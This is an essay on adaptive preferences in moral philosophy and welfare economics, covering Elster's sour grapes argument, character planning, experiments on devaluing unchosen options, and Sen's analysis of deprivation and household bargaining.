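# Adaptive Preferences and Transformative Experience: When Changed Preferences Carry Authority

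## Preferences, their origins and three kinds of authority

What people want depends partly on what happens to them. Moral philosophers and decision theorists study this dependence in their work on adaptive preferences and transformative experiences. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to the options a person has. A transformative experience changes what a person cares about, or teaches her something she could not have learned without it.

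The philosopher David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager with some talent for music and some for philosophy. What she wants most is to compose great music. It becomes clear that she is nowhere near good enough, so she takes up philosophy, and with time she comes to prefer it even to the musical career she had hoped for. Now take a woman who is deciding whether to enter a religious order. At present she ranks her work and her friends far above a life of prayer. She has good reason to think that after a few years inside she would rank them the other way round and be glad she had joined. (Choosing to become a parent, the example philosophers discuss most, has much the same structure.)

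Whether the resulting preference counts may depend on timing, since the music lover has already changed, while the other woman can still prevent her change. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2017) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. Once an experience has transformed a person, what she wants may now be better for her than the alternatives. But a different transformation might have been better for her earlier self.

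### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or state of affairs above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They belong to someone and always involve at least two things, whereas a person can desire a single thing.

Suppose a music lover ranks composing first, philosophy second and law third. If composing becomes unavailable, she chooses philosophy over law, but she already preferred philosophy to law, so, as Enoch points out, her ranking has not changed. Her preference has adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, even supposing she could have been a great composer.

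Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences. Decision theorists assign a higher utility to A than to B exactly when she prefers A to B. They can do this only if her preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it, but in the early twentieth century they began to take preferences as basic and define utility from them.

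A bare ranking leaves out how much more a person wants one thing than another. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, recovered this information from the way people rank gambles. On their approach the value of an uncertain option is its expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose the young music lover assigns a utility of 100 to succeeding as a composer, 60 to being a philosopher and 0 to failing as a composer. (Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.) If her chance of success in music is one in five, trying for it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. Philosophy, which we can assume is a safe choice, has an expected utility of 60. She should therefore choose philosophy, and would have reason to try music only if her chance of success rose above 60 percent.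 Learning that she lacks talent lowers her chance of success but doesn't change her utilities. If some years later her utility for succeeding as a composer has dropped to 50, however, her preferences have changed, and she would turn music down even if success were certain.

Some economists have doubted that changes of this second sort are needed to explain anything. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all consistent with stable underlying preferences, given changes in people's information, prices and incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences collects evidence against this view: appetites vary with blood sugar, hormones and age, most people remember their own tastes changing, and self-restraint and the refinement of taste are hard to make sense of if only beliefs change. The woman considering the religious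 order would no doubt learn a great deal inside, but it would be strange to say that only her beliefs had changed.

Expected utility theory covers how to act on the utilities one has, but not whether the music lover should use her old utilities or her new ones. Philosophers who follow David Hume would add that we can rationally criticize a basic preference, one that does not rest on other preferences, only for being inconsistent with the person's other preferences. If they are right, any objection to a changed preference must come from outside the theory of rational choice.

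### Preference satisfaction as a theory of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. One of the leading accounts is the desire-fulfillment theory, also called the preference-satisfaction theory. According to its simplest form, as stated in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), getting what we want is good in itself for us, and wanting something that does not come about is bad for us. Most of its defenders think that fulfilling a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. A desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction.

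The theory is plausible because it is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Economists had another reason to favor it, since they can observe choices but not pleasure. In 1920, the economist A. C. Pigou still treated desires as an indirect measure of people's states of mind, which he thought were what mattered. Later welfare economists dropped states of mind and equated well-being with the satisfaction of preferences.

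We can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world, and the simple theory has trouble because it implies that both should be equally good. The social theorist Jon Elster made this problem famous. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He opens the chapter of the same name by asking why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when the wants themselves may come from a process that pre-empts the choice. In his preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton describes two ways the theory then fails as a guide to treating others. If people adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so the theory could not tell us what to do. Even where it does give an answer, the answer looks wrong, because the fox would have been better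 off with the grapes.

Adding desires also causes problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* retells a case from Derek Parfit about a free and always available drug. Anyone who starts taking it wakes each morning with a very strong desire for more. Taking it brings no pleasure, but going without brings severe suffering. If a life goes better the more fulfilled desires it contains, one has excellent reason to become an addict. A desire theorist can answer by giving priority to preferences about the shape of one's life as a whole, since most people would prefer not to live as addicts. This answer handles the drug case but does less for the encyclopedia's next one, in which an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age can now leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life, so he chooses to stay. His preference is about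 his life as a whole, but he has it because of his confined upbringing.

The usual repair is the informed-desire theory, which holds that a person's good is what she would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. Her craving for cherry pie carries no weight if she would lose it on learning that she is now allergic to cherries. James Griffin objected that getting what a person would want if better informed may not benefit her as she actually is, just as caviar may not benefit a man who hasn't acquired the taste. The music lover raises a different difficulty, since she may already know perfectly well what both careers are like, and full information might not change her new ranking.

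### Three kinds of authority

Whether a preference "counts" is hard to settle partly because, as Dorsey (2017) observes in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, preferences matter in several domains, including morality, the personal good and political justice. The authority of a preference is the weight it deserves. It can deserve weight as a guide to the person's well-being, as a claim on other people's respect, or as a basis for her own rational choice.

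**Well-being.** If the desire theory is true, satisfying a preference is itself part of a person's good. If it is false, and things like friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them, a person's preferences may still be evidence of what is good for her, because people usually know a fair amount about their own lives. Adaptation clearly weakens this evidence. As Enoch notes, the fact that the grapes are out of reach is no evidence that they are sour. It is much less clear whether adaptation matters if the desire theory is true. Enoch compares a simple preference to an itch, which gives one a reason to scratch regardless of what caused it. A desire theorist might reply that people form preferences, unlike itches, in response to reasons, so it matters how they formed them. Enoch accepts this but doubts that it helps the desire theorist. Once she builds good and bad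 reasons into her notion of a preference, her theory has little advantage over the view that some things are good for us whatever we want.

**Respect.** A person's consent can make a gift of what would otherwise be theft. Her wishes also give others a reason not to interfere with her, and sometimes a reason to help, as when we help a friend with a project we think slightly foolish. Her wishes can have this authority even if she is wrong about her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on well-being points out that someone could consistently oppose all paternalistic interference while holding that what is good for people has little to do with what they want. But saying yes is not enough, since a victim who hands his wallet to an armed robber does not make the robber its owner.

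**One's own choice.** People mostly deliberate from their preferences without asking where they came from. On Enoch's account, a man who has no idea that a preference of his is adaptive ought, given what he knows, to treat it like any other. Discovering a preference's origin can change how a person treats it. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagined a car salesman who makes himself like his brand's useless accessories to sell them better. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. He remembers how he came to want them and decides not to act on the preference. Millgram concluded that it was never a genuine desire. That is a strong conclusion, since one could also say that the desire was real but the salesman had stopped treating it as a reason.

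A preference can have one of these kinds of authority and lack another. Suppose the music lover, who now prefers philosophy, lets a friend take her instruments. Enoch argues that the friend has not stolen them, and that both of them would have grounds to complain if the state forbade the gift. Her consent is valid even though it rests on an adaptive preference. But that preference is poor evidence that she would have had a worse life as a successful composer. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that an adapted preference can be a good reason for a person to give or withhold consent but a bad reason for allocating resources or opportunities to others. Giving up music was sensible in her circumstances, but a school would be wrong to cut its music lessons because of her example, since its other pupils' circumstances may differ.

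### Autonomy, origin and content

In a variant of the case, the music lover had the talent after all, but someone lied to her about it. She still prefers philosophy, is glad that she does, and offers her friend the instruments. Enoch thinks her consent may lack its full force, even if the friend had nothing to do with the lie.

Philosophers usually explain judgments like this by appeal to autonomy, which means governing oneself by one's own desires and values. Enoch distinguishes two things the word can cover. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine how it goes. A person can have one without the other. Someone who stops a weak-willed friend from breaking a resolution may bring the friend's life closer to her commitments while overriding her choice. Neither value requires a person to be self-sufficient or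 to have preferences without outside causes. Everyone's preferences have outside causes, so a theory of autonomy needs an account of which ones matter.

How a preference arose is a separate question from what it is a preference for. John Rawls imagined a person of great intellectual talent whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. We can suppose that she knows all her options and that nobody has deceived or pressured her. If anything is wrong with her preference, it is the object. In Breakey's example, Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her athletic talent and coerced her into relentless tennis practice as a child. Now an adult and free of them, she loves the game and would count losing it as a real loss. The serious wrong lies in how she came to tennis, not in tennis itself. Breakey argues that stopping her from playing would harm her, and that respecting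 her may well mean respecting this preference despite its history.

Amy's case suggests that we shouldn't conclude too quickly that a preference is worthless because it has a bad origin. It would be just as hasty to judge a preference only by its object. Enoch asks us to imagine someone who wants something bad until other people, by unjust means, get her to want something better. Her new preference still seems less than fully her own.

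Philosophers disagree about whether a lack of autonomy or a loss of well-being should define a troubling adaptive preference. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader warns that if we define the preferences of people who go along with their own deprivation as failures of autonomy, we are especially likely to discount what they tell us about their own lives. Enoch answers worries of this kind by arguing that finding a choice not fully autonomous does not insult the person or imply anything about her agency or moral responsibility. He adds that it is not in itself a reason to interfere, and that interventions tend to have significant drawbacks and at best partly succeed. These points are fair, but he also holds that a lack of autonomy weakens one of the main reasons for leaving people alone, which is close to what Khader fears. Dorsey doubts that adaptation is the right thing to focus on at all. He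 takes no stand on whether the standard examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. If he is right, someone who objects to the music lover's preference has to find some other fault in it, such as the lie.

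## Sour grapes and deliberate character planning

Elster thinks the fox's new preference is flawed because of the process that produced it. He first made the argument in a chapter of Sen and Williams's essay collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and repeated it with small changes in *Sour Grapes* a year later. His target is utilitarianism, the theory that the right choice is the one that produces the most total utility. His account of how wants adapt is useful even to non-utilitarians, since it also tries to explain why some ways of adjusting to one's circumstances are respectable.

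### The argument against utilitarianism

The argument runs as follows:

1. Utilitarianism ranks options only by how well they satisfy people's wants.
2. People sometimes want what they do because of the options open to them.
3. In those cases their wants are an effect of the very restriction that the ranking is supposed to assess.
4. So the ranking cannot justify the restriction.

If someone else gets the grapes, a utilitarian finds no loss to the fox, because the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would go without them, so his opinion is an odd reason for letting him go without. Utilitarians cannot account for this objection because they do not consider how a want arose. In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams remark that once utilitarians have recorded a person's utility, they take no direct account of anything else about him. Sen and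 Williams compare the individual's importance to that of a single petrol tank in an analysis of national fuel consumption.

The step from the third claim to the fourth is open to challenge. A utilitarian can agree that the fox lost his taste for grapes because he couldn't reach them, and still ask what good they would do him now. An anesthetic may be the only reason a patient feels no pain, but that doesn't mean he is secretly in pain. Elster therefore needs a case in which going by satisfaction gives a plainly wrong answer, and he takes the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He gives no numbers, but these totals of utility fit his assumptions:

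| | Pre-industrial society | Early industrial society | Industrial society with wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people's earlier wants | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| By people's later wants | 2 | 7 | 12 |

Before industrialization, people live in the society they consider the best of the three. Industrialization raises their incomes and makes them want even higher ones. They would now be miserable if they had to go back, but they are less satisfied (7) than people were before (10), because they want something better that they can't yet have.

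If utilities are ordinal, meaning that they only rank options, people prefer the old society by their earlier wants and the new one by their later wants, so a utilitarian can't recommend either. If they are cardinal, meaning that we can add up amounts of satisfaction, the old society's 10 exceeds the new one's 7, and Britain should have stayed as it was. Elster finds this unacceptable because he thinks that people's wants had been confined by what they could get and that industrialization released them. He argues that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always count for more than the largest gain in autonomy. We don't want to solve social problems with huge doses of tranquilizers, he says, and we shouldn't want people to tranquilize themselves by adapting. He grants that the pursuit of material goods eventually becomes a kind of enslavement, but denies that early industrialization had reached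 that point.

A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes raised by frequent promotions. Elster suggests that frequent promotions might instead have freed the soldiers from adaptive preferences, so that they began to really want promotion. The difference matters because a utilitarian can discount frustration that rests on irrational expectations, but not frustration that comes from wanting more. If the new industrial workers had foolish hopes, the example no longer counts against utilitarianism. Elster replies that even a realistic, modest chance of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied, and that a moral theory shouldn't depend on facts of this kind. He admits that he isn't confident in either reply and that this leaves a gap in his argument.

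Mongin (1991) raises a different objection in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*. Elster has pre-industrial villagers rank industrial societies, which requires them to foresee a world nobody had seen. A utilitarian who compares only the 10 and the 7 needs far less information. The objection doesn't affect Elster's main comparison, which also uses only those two figures. It is a stronger objection to his claim that people's wants became more autonomous, because that claim relies on the villagers wanting a society that did not yet exist.

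### How adaptation differs from its neighbors

Elster defines adaptive preference formation as a causal process that happens without the person's awareness. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves the tension by adjusting the wants to fit the options. He takes the idea from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who called the discomfort of conflicting attitudes and beliefs cognitive dissonance and held that people are driven to reduce it. Elster carefully distinguishes adaptive preference formation from several other processes that have similar causes or results.

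Jon Elster imagines failing to get a promotion he has coveted. If he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he is rationalizing: he has changed his beliefs about the situation but still wants the job. If he comes to feel that the top job isn't worth having, his preference has adapted. If he notices that his present job leaves him plenty of free time and sets about arranging his life to enjoy it, he is engaged in character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's own desires. Unlike adaptation, character planning requires a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have.

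The fox fits the definition badly. He still likes sweet grapes but forms a false belief about these ones, which he declares too green in La Fontaine's French version. Elster concedes that La Fontaine's fox is deluded in his perception, which makes the case closer to rationalization. Breakey makes the same complaint and reserves the name "sour grapes" for this kind of mistake, while defending people who simply stop wanting what they can't get. Some of the disagreement about adaptive preferences comes from using the fox to illustrate both false beliefs and changed desires.

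Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation. A farm laborer who doesn't want to move to the city may like it once he is there. His new preference should survive a return to the countryside if he has learned what city life is like, but going back will reverse it if he has merely got used to the city. Elster treats this reversibility as the practical, though imperfect, sign of adaptation. Utilitarians can account for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. They could arrange for everyone to spend every second year of childhood on a farm, but Elster suspects that people raised this way would be better informed but have less character.

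In precommitment, people restrict their options because of what they already want, whereas in adaptation the restriction comes before the preference. Some people, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Precommitment can turn into adaptation, since a couple may stay together for years because of a barrier they put up themselves. Mongin gives the example of a soldier who asks to go to the front. He may only want to put himself where he has to fight, or he may also hope that fighting will make him braver, which would be character planning.

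**Manipulation.** The political theorist Steven Lukes said the supreme exercise of power is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he denies that this benefit explains the contentment. The subjects would find constant frustration intolerable, and he thinks this is enough to explain why they adapt.

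Elster mentions addiction only in passing. It differs from adaptation, which starts from going without something, because an addict's craving grows from getting the drug. Addiction can also be irreversible, so a lasting new preference doesn't prove that the person learned anything.

Elster calls preferences counteradaptive when they move away from what is available, as when someone in Paris would rather be in London and someone in London would rather be in Paris. In an example he takes from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, a person with an appetite for change starts with half a unit of one good and one and a half units of another. He accepts a swap for (3/4, 1/2), then for (1/4, 3/4), then for (3/8, 1/4). Each time he gets more of whichever good he had less of and thinks he has done well, but his total falls from 2 units to 5/8. Freeing him from this habit would make him both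 better off and more autonomous. Elster thinks adaptive preferences are the harder problem because, in their case, welfare and autonomy can conflict.

Elster also expects character planning to differ from adaptation in ways an observer could see. People who plan can match their desires to their options fairly exactly, while people who adapt tend to overshoot and become meeker than they need to be. Planners also raise their opinion of what they have, whereas adapters lower their opinion of what they can't get. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory can't easily express this last contrast. Suppose the fox values grapes at 8 and berries at 5. He can end up preferring berries by six points if grapes fall to −1 or if berries rise to 14. Only the gaps between utilities are meaningful, so the two changes are equivalent unless some third food keeps its value throughout. Elster still thinks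 we can usually tell planning from adaptation only by looking at how the preference arose.

### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want, but he has a test that rules out one way of lacking autonomy. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free to do it and free not to do it, then necessity has not shaped her want, though other disreputable causes may have. The fox wants to leave the grapes alone and is free to do so, but he doesn't pass the test because he isn't free to eat them. He would pass if someone brought him a ladder and he still left the grapes alone.

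It is less clear that the test clears everyone it should, or only those it should. The orphan monk wants to stay in his monastery and knows that he is free to leave. On Elster's test his want is not adaptive, even though he acquired it when he had nowhere else to go. Elster could defend this result by pointing out that adaptive preferences are reversible, so a want that survives the lifting of a restriction was probably never adaptive. That may be right about the fox and his grapes, but a habit of thirty years could easily outlast the restriction that caused it. Later in the chapter, Elster cites Aristotle's view that in judging what someone does we need to know whether he had a choice at some earlier stage, and it is natural to ask the same about what someone wants.

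The test has the opposite problem with a prisoner who has always loved solitude. He fails it because he isn't free to leave his cell, even though prison didn't cause his taste for solitude. Elster offers weaker evidence for such cases. If the prisoner still longs for the sea and for decent food, prison has evidently not limited his wants to what he can have there, which is some reason to think it didn't cause his love of solitude either. The more a person wants beyond what she can get, the less likely it is that her options have shaped her wants in general.

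This evidence is missing when the best thing a person can get is also what she would most like to have. A successful Stoic is in that position, and so is someone whose wants have thoroughly adapted. For these cases Elster tentatively proposes a further condition. Call the preferences a person has with one set of options P₁ and those she has with another set P₂. Then

there should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

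When his options change, a person may become indifferent between things he used to rank, or begin to rank things he was indifferent between, but he shouldn't reverse a strict preference. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. In Elster's grimmer example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he would most like to be a guard, even more than to be free, and ranks being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment and still ranked being a guard below both, Elster would see truly Stoic self-mastery.

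Mongin noticed that Elster's two signs of autonomy conflict in Elster's main example. The industrial workers want a society they can't yet have, which counts in favor of their autonomy. But they used to prefer the old society to the early industrial one and now prefer the reverse, and a strict reversal counts against their autonomy. Elster could say that he needs the no-reversal condition only where the other sign is missing. That would save the example, but it would make the condition a rough clue rather than a requirement of autonomy. The condition would also need exceptions for learning, since someone who hates olives until he has eaten a dozen reverses a strict preference without being any less autonomous.

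### Incoherence and covert influence

Later philosophers have tried to explain why planning is better than adaptation without relying on Elster's idea of a drive. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. A person with sour grapes changes her ranking of two particular things without rethinking what makes things of that kind desirable, whereas a character planner can change her reasons along with her ranking.

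*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), which builds on Bovens, describes a man with a long drive to work who must choose between an economical car and one with an elegant interior. He prefers the economical car because he cares more about fuel, but then learns that he can't buy it. If he now decides that interiors matter more, something has gone wrong, because his only reason for caring about fuel was his long drive, which hasn't changed. He can sensibly buy the elegant car and stop thinking about the economical one, since he can't have it, but that is no reason to revise his opinion of its merits. Enoch also suggests that adaptive preferences may be preferences people form for the wrong kind of reason.

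An advantage of Bovens's view is that we can look for incoherence in a person's preferences without knowing how her mind works. But suppose the man adapts more thoroughly. He stops caring about fuel or money in any context, and ends up with a consistent outlook in which elegance is what counts. An unconscious drive could have produced all of this. The philosopher David Zimmerman made a similar criticism in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003). Colburn reports that Zimmerman thought Bovens was wrong to focus on the content of the preferences and so overlooked important kinds of adaptation. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* handles this case better. On its account, the man makes a mistake whenever he reweighs his reasons because a car is unavailable, even if the new weights are consistent with each other. But to apply this account, we again need to know why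 he changed them.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, returns to how the preference arose. He finds three contrasts between adaptation and planning in Elster and thinks none is quite right. Elster calls adaptation "purely causal", but planning presumably has causes too. Elster also says that adaptation is unconscious, but so are most ways of forming a preference, and hunger doesn't reduce a person's autonomy by making her want lunch. Finally, Elster says that drives produce adaptive preferences while higher-order preferences guide planning. But a woman in a chauvinist society might adapt by coming to want to have only obedient desires, and this higher-order preference might then suppress her reluctance to wash the dishes.

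Colburn proposes that adaptation involves covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it is hidden from her. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. If they learn about the trick, they may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the desire as a mere craving. Either way, the trick alone no longer explains a preference they sincerely hold. Colburn thinks the fox is in the same position, since he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that his only ground for the belief is that he can't reach them. For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and a person under covert influence hasn't decided for herself. Character planning is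 never covert. Ordinary hunger isn't either, because someone who learns that an empty stomach made her want lunch still wants it for the same reason.

This improves on "unconscious", but it works best for the fox, who has a belief to lose. Suppose a man's desire for a promotion simply faded after he failed to get it. A friend suggests that it faded because he had no chance. He thinks about it, agrees, and still doesn't want the job. The explanation is still correct, though it is no longer hidden from him. So either his preference is not adaptive, which seems wrong on Elster's definition, or adaptation is not always covert.

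In a footnote, Colburn mentions another worry of Zimmerman's, about people with very few options who consciously set out to get rid of every desire that makes them unhappy. Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation, finds it much more troubling than ordinary character planning, and doubts that Elster can tell the two apart. Colburn can't easily do so either, since self-abnegation need not involve anything covert. He allows that something may be wrong with a person's situation even when nothing is wrong with her planning. One can also consider the person's own appraisal of her new preference, as Donald Bruckner does in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009).

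### A Stoic, a Buddhist and a jilted lover

A Stoic tries to want only what he can control. He does so deliberately, can explain why, and applies the same principle to wealth, health and reputation. He therefore counts as a character planner on all three accounts: he acts on a second-order desire, his preferences are coherent, and nothing is hidden from him. Elster even thinks he can be free in an important sense, because a free man is one who is free to do everything he autonomously wants to do. Isaiah Berlin had objected that if freedom were simply the satisfaction of desires, one could make people freer by conditioning them to want less. Elster agrees about conditioning but makes an exception for people who reshape their own desires. This exception is hard to accept without limit. A Stoic slave who has trained himself to want nothing his master can refuse may have admirable self-command,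 but he is still a slave. This is again Zimmerman's point about self-abnegation, and Elster partly answers it by adding that a person's freedom also depends on how many important things she is free to do and free not to do.

Buddhist practice aims to loosen desire itself. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Elster quotes at the head of his chapter, said that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it exposed the illusion of desire instead of depending on an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist who gives up wanting the grapes has no need to think them sour. She too passes Elster's test and Colburn's. She also passes Bovens's, though perhaps too easily, because someone with hardly any preferences left has little that could be incoherent. Elster doubts whether she would be happy. He agrees with Leibniz that some restlessness is essential to happiness, and concludes that a sensible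 planner would aim for wants slightly beyond her means.

It is also unclear whether she can succeed by trying. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster says that he used to be too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character. He adds that some states come about only as by-products of doing something else. An insomniac who tries hard to sleep stays awake, and a person straining to be free of desire still strongly desires that freedom. She may need a teacher who uses indirect methods. Colburn allows that someone who fails at open character planning might decide to entrust himself to a master of covert techniques, and that this decision would still be his own.

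Suppose a man whose lover has left him tries to talk himself out of love. He burns her letters, goes out with friends and makes a list of her faults, which he reads whenever he misses her. Elster would call this character planning because it is deliberate. But Elster also considers disparaging what one can't have typical of sour grapes. Breakey thinks that telling oneself to get over somebody is a perfectly reasonable way to adapt, even without anything like a Stoic's training. But he also describes people who scorn what they have lost while still wanting it underneath. If the man's contempt would vanish as soon as she came back, he has only covered up his love.

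On the other accounts, the verdict depends on how he uses the list. He may treat it as a technique, knowing that her faults are no worse than they were in the spring and that he dwells on them only to want her less. Then nothing is covert and he has no false beliefs. Or the list may persuade him that her frankness was really cruelty, though he still admires frankness in his friends. Bovens can then point to the mismatch between his opinion of her and his other opinions, and Colburn can say that the man couldn't hold the new opinion if he saw that heartbreak was his only ground for it. If he started with the technique and ended up persuaded, as people probably often do, his method was open but the resulting belief is still unfounded. It therefore seems better to ask separately whether he has good grounds for his new opinion of her and whether he has a good reason to want her less, since he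 can have the reason without the grounds.

### Experiments on devaluing what one cannot have

Experiments can provide evidence on whether the process exists and whether people are aware of it, though they can't settle which of these changes deserve respect. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had more than two hundred women students rate eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio. Each student then chose one of two products as a gift and rated all eight again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially if the student had first rated the two about equally. Students who received a product without choosing it showed no such change. Brehm argued that the rejected product's good points created dissonance, which the students reduced by thinking less of it.

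For more than fifty years psychologists used versions of this design without noticing a flaw that M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen described in 2010. Ratings are imprecise, and choices partly reflect what people already liked. Suppose a student rates the toaster and the radio 5 each, but her steady liking is 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio. She will probably choose the toaster. If her second ratings happen to be more accurate, they will be 6 and 4, and it will look as if choosing widened the gap between them, even though her preferences didn't change. Chen and Risen showed that the same apparent change occurs when people rank the items twice before choosing, so the choice can't have caused it.

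Later researchers measured how much change remains after subtracting this artifact. One method compares people who choose after the first rating and before the second with people who choose after both. In another, by Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010), participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, but the screen showed only nonsense. Such choices can't reveal an existing preference, yet people still rated a destination higher after "choosing" it, and did not when a computer chose for them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maya Enisman and colleagues pooled about forty artifact-free studies with some two thousand participants and found a modest but real average effect of around 0.4 standard deviations.

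Brehm's students, however, chose to give up the radio, whereas the fox had no choice about the grapes. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent (2020) came closer to the fox's situation in six experiments with about 1,300 people. They gave participants a test and told some of them, at random, that they had done badly. Those participants expected a top score on a later attempt to bring them less happiness than the others did. When people in both groups then got a top score, they were about equally happy. This is good evidence for sour grapes, but perhaps for the fox's kind and not Elster's, because the participants wrongly predicted how success would feel, and it isn't obvious that they had stopped wanting it.

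The evidence that the process is unconscious is weaker than one would expect from Elster's definition. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported that, after choosing between art prints, patients with amnesia changed their rankings of the prints as much as healthy people did, though they could not remember what they had chosen. That study used the flawed design. When Moti Salti and colleagues (2014) corrected for the flaw in healthy volunteers, the change in preference was closely tied to remembering the choice. These results are compatible with an unconscious process, since people may well remember choosing the toaster without knowing that the choice changed their opinion of the radio. But they give little support to Colburn's stronger claim that the process must be unconscious. To test that claim, an experimenter would have to explain the effect to people who have just shown it and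 see whether their old preferences come back.

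## Desires shaped by oppression and deprivation

Elster objected to the unconscious process by which the fox loses his taste for grapes, and his objection applies to rich and poor alike. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about adaptive preferences mostly in poor people, particularly women in India. They were troubled by contentment with too little, and much less by whether that contentment was irrational. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) grants that it makes good sense for people with little hope to limit their desires to what seems feasible, since this can spare them serious disappointment. A landless laborer who did so deliberately would be a character planner by Elster's standards, but Sen would still refuse to infer from her contentment that she was doing well.

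### Sen's case against measuring satisfaction

Sen argues against welfarism, the view that the value of a state of affairs depends only on people's utilities, whether utility means happiness or the fulfillment of desire. He argues that hunger, illness and overwork are bad for the people who suffer them. But people who have lived with them long enough may become resigned and learn to take pleasure in small mercies. They then score higher for happiness and fulfilled desires, although they are no better fed. So neither score can be the measure of how well their lives are going.

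A determined desire theorist would reject the first step and say that hunger is bad for people only because they want to eat. Sen answers that being sick or undernourished harms a person directly, whatever she says when asked about her welfare. He still counts being able to be happy as one good among others, so a hungry person who is cheerful is presumably better off than one who is miserable, though hunger still harms her.

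Some anthropologists observed that a typical Indian village woman, asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. They inferred that the idea of personal welfare had no application in her society. Sen thinks these women's attitude helps keep them worse off, and he uses bargaining theory to explain how. Members of a household all gain by cooperating, but their interests conflict over how to divide the gains. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, each measured against what that party would have if cooperation broke down. Sen adds that a person will tend to get a worse deal if she values her own well-being less.

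He gives no formula for this effect, but a small example shows how it could work. Suppose a couple has ten units of food to divide, and neither gets any if they fall out. If each cares only about his or her own food, Nash's solution gives them five units each. Now suppose the wife counts every unit her husband eats as worth a third of a unit to her, while he still thinks only of himself. If she eats x units, the solution maximizes

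(x + (10 − x)/3) × (10 − x)

which gives x = 2.5. She now eats half as much as before. But by her own reckoning she scores 2.5 + 7.5/3 = 5, exactly what a more selfish wife would score with an equal share. A measure of satisfaction records no loss, even though her attitude has cost her half her food.

Many loving spouses would recognize themselves in this wife, and it would be odd to treat all devotion to others as a symptom of deprivation. Sen allows for this by distinguishing a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all the goals she has reason to pursue, including other people's good. Her devotion to her family may have a strong claim on our respect, but it doesn't improve the nourishment she gets from two and a half units of food.

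### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, which the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted the year after the great Bengal famine (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen reported that 48.5 percent of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did. Almost all of the gap came from the answer "indifferent", which 45.6 percent of the widowers and none of the widows gave, leaving 2.9 percent of widowers and 2.5 percent of widows who said they were ill. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so Sen doubted that their health was really so much better. He concluded that they had learned not to complain of poor health, or not to notice it.

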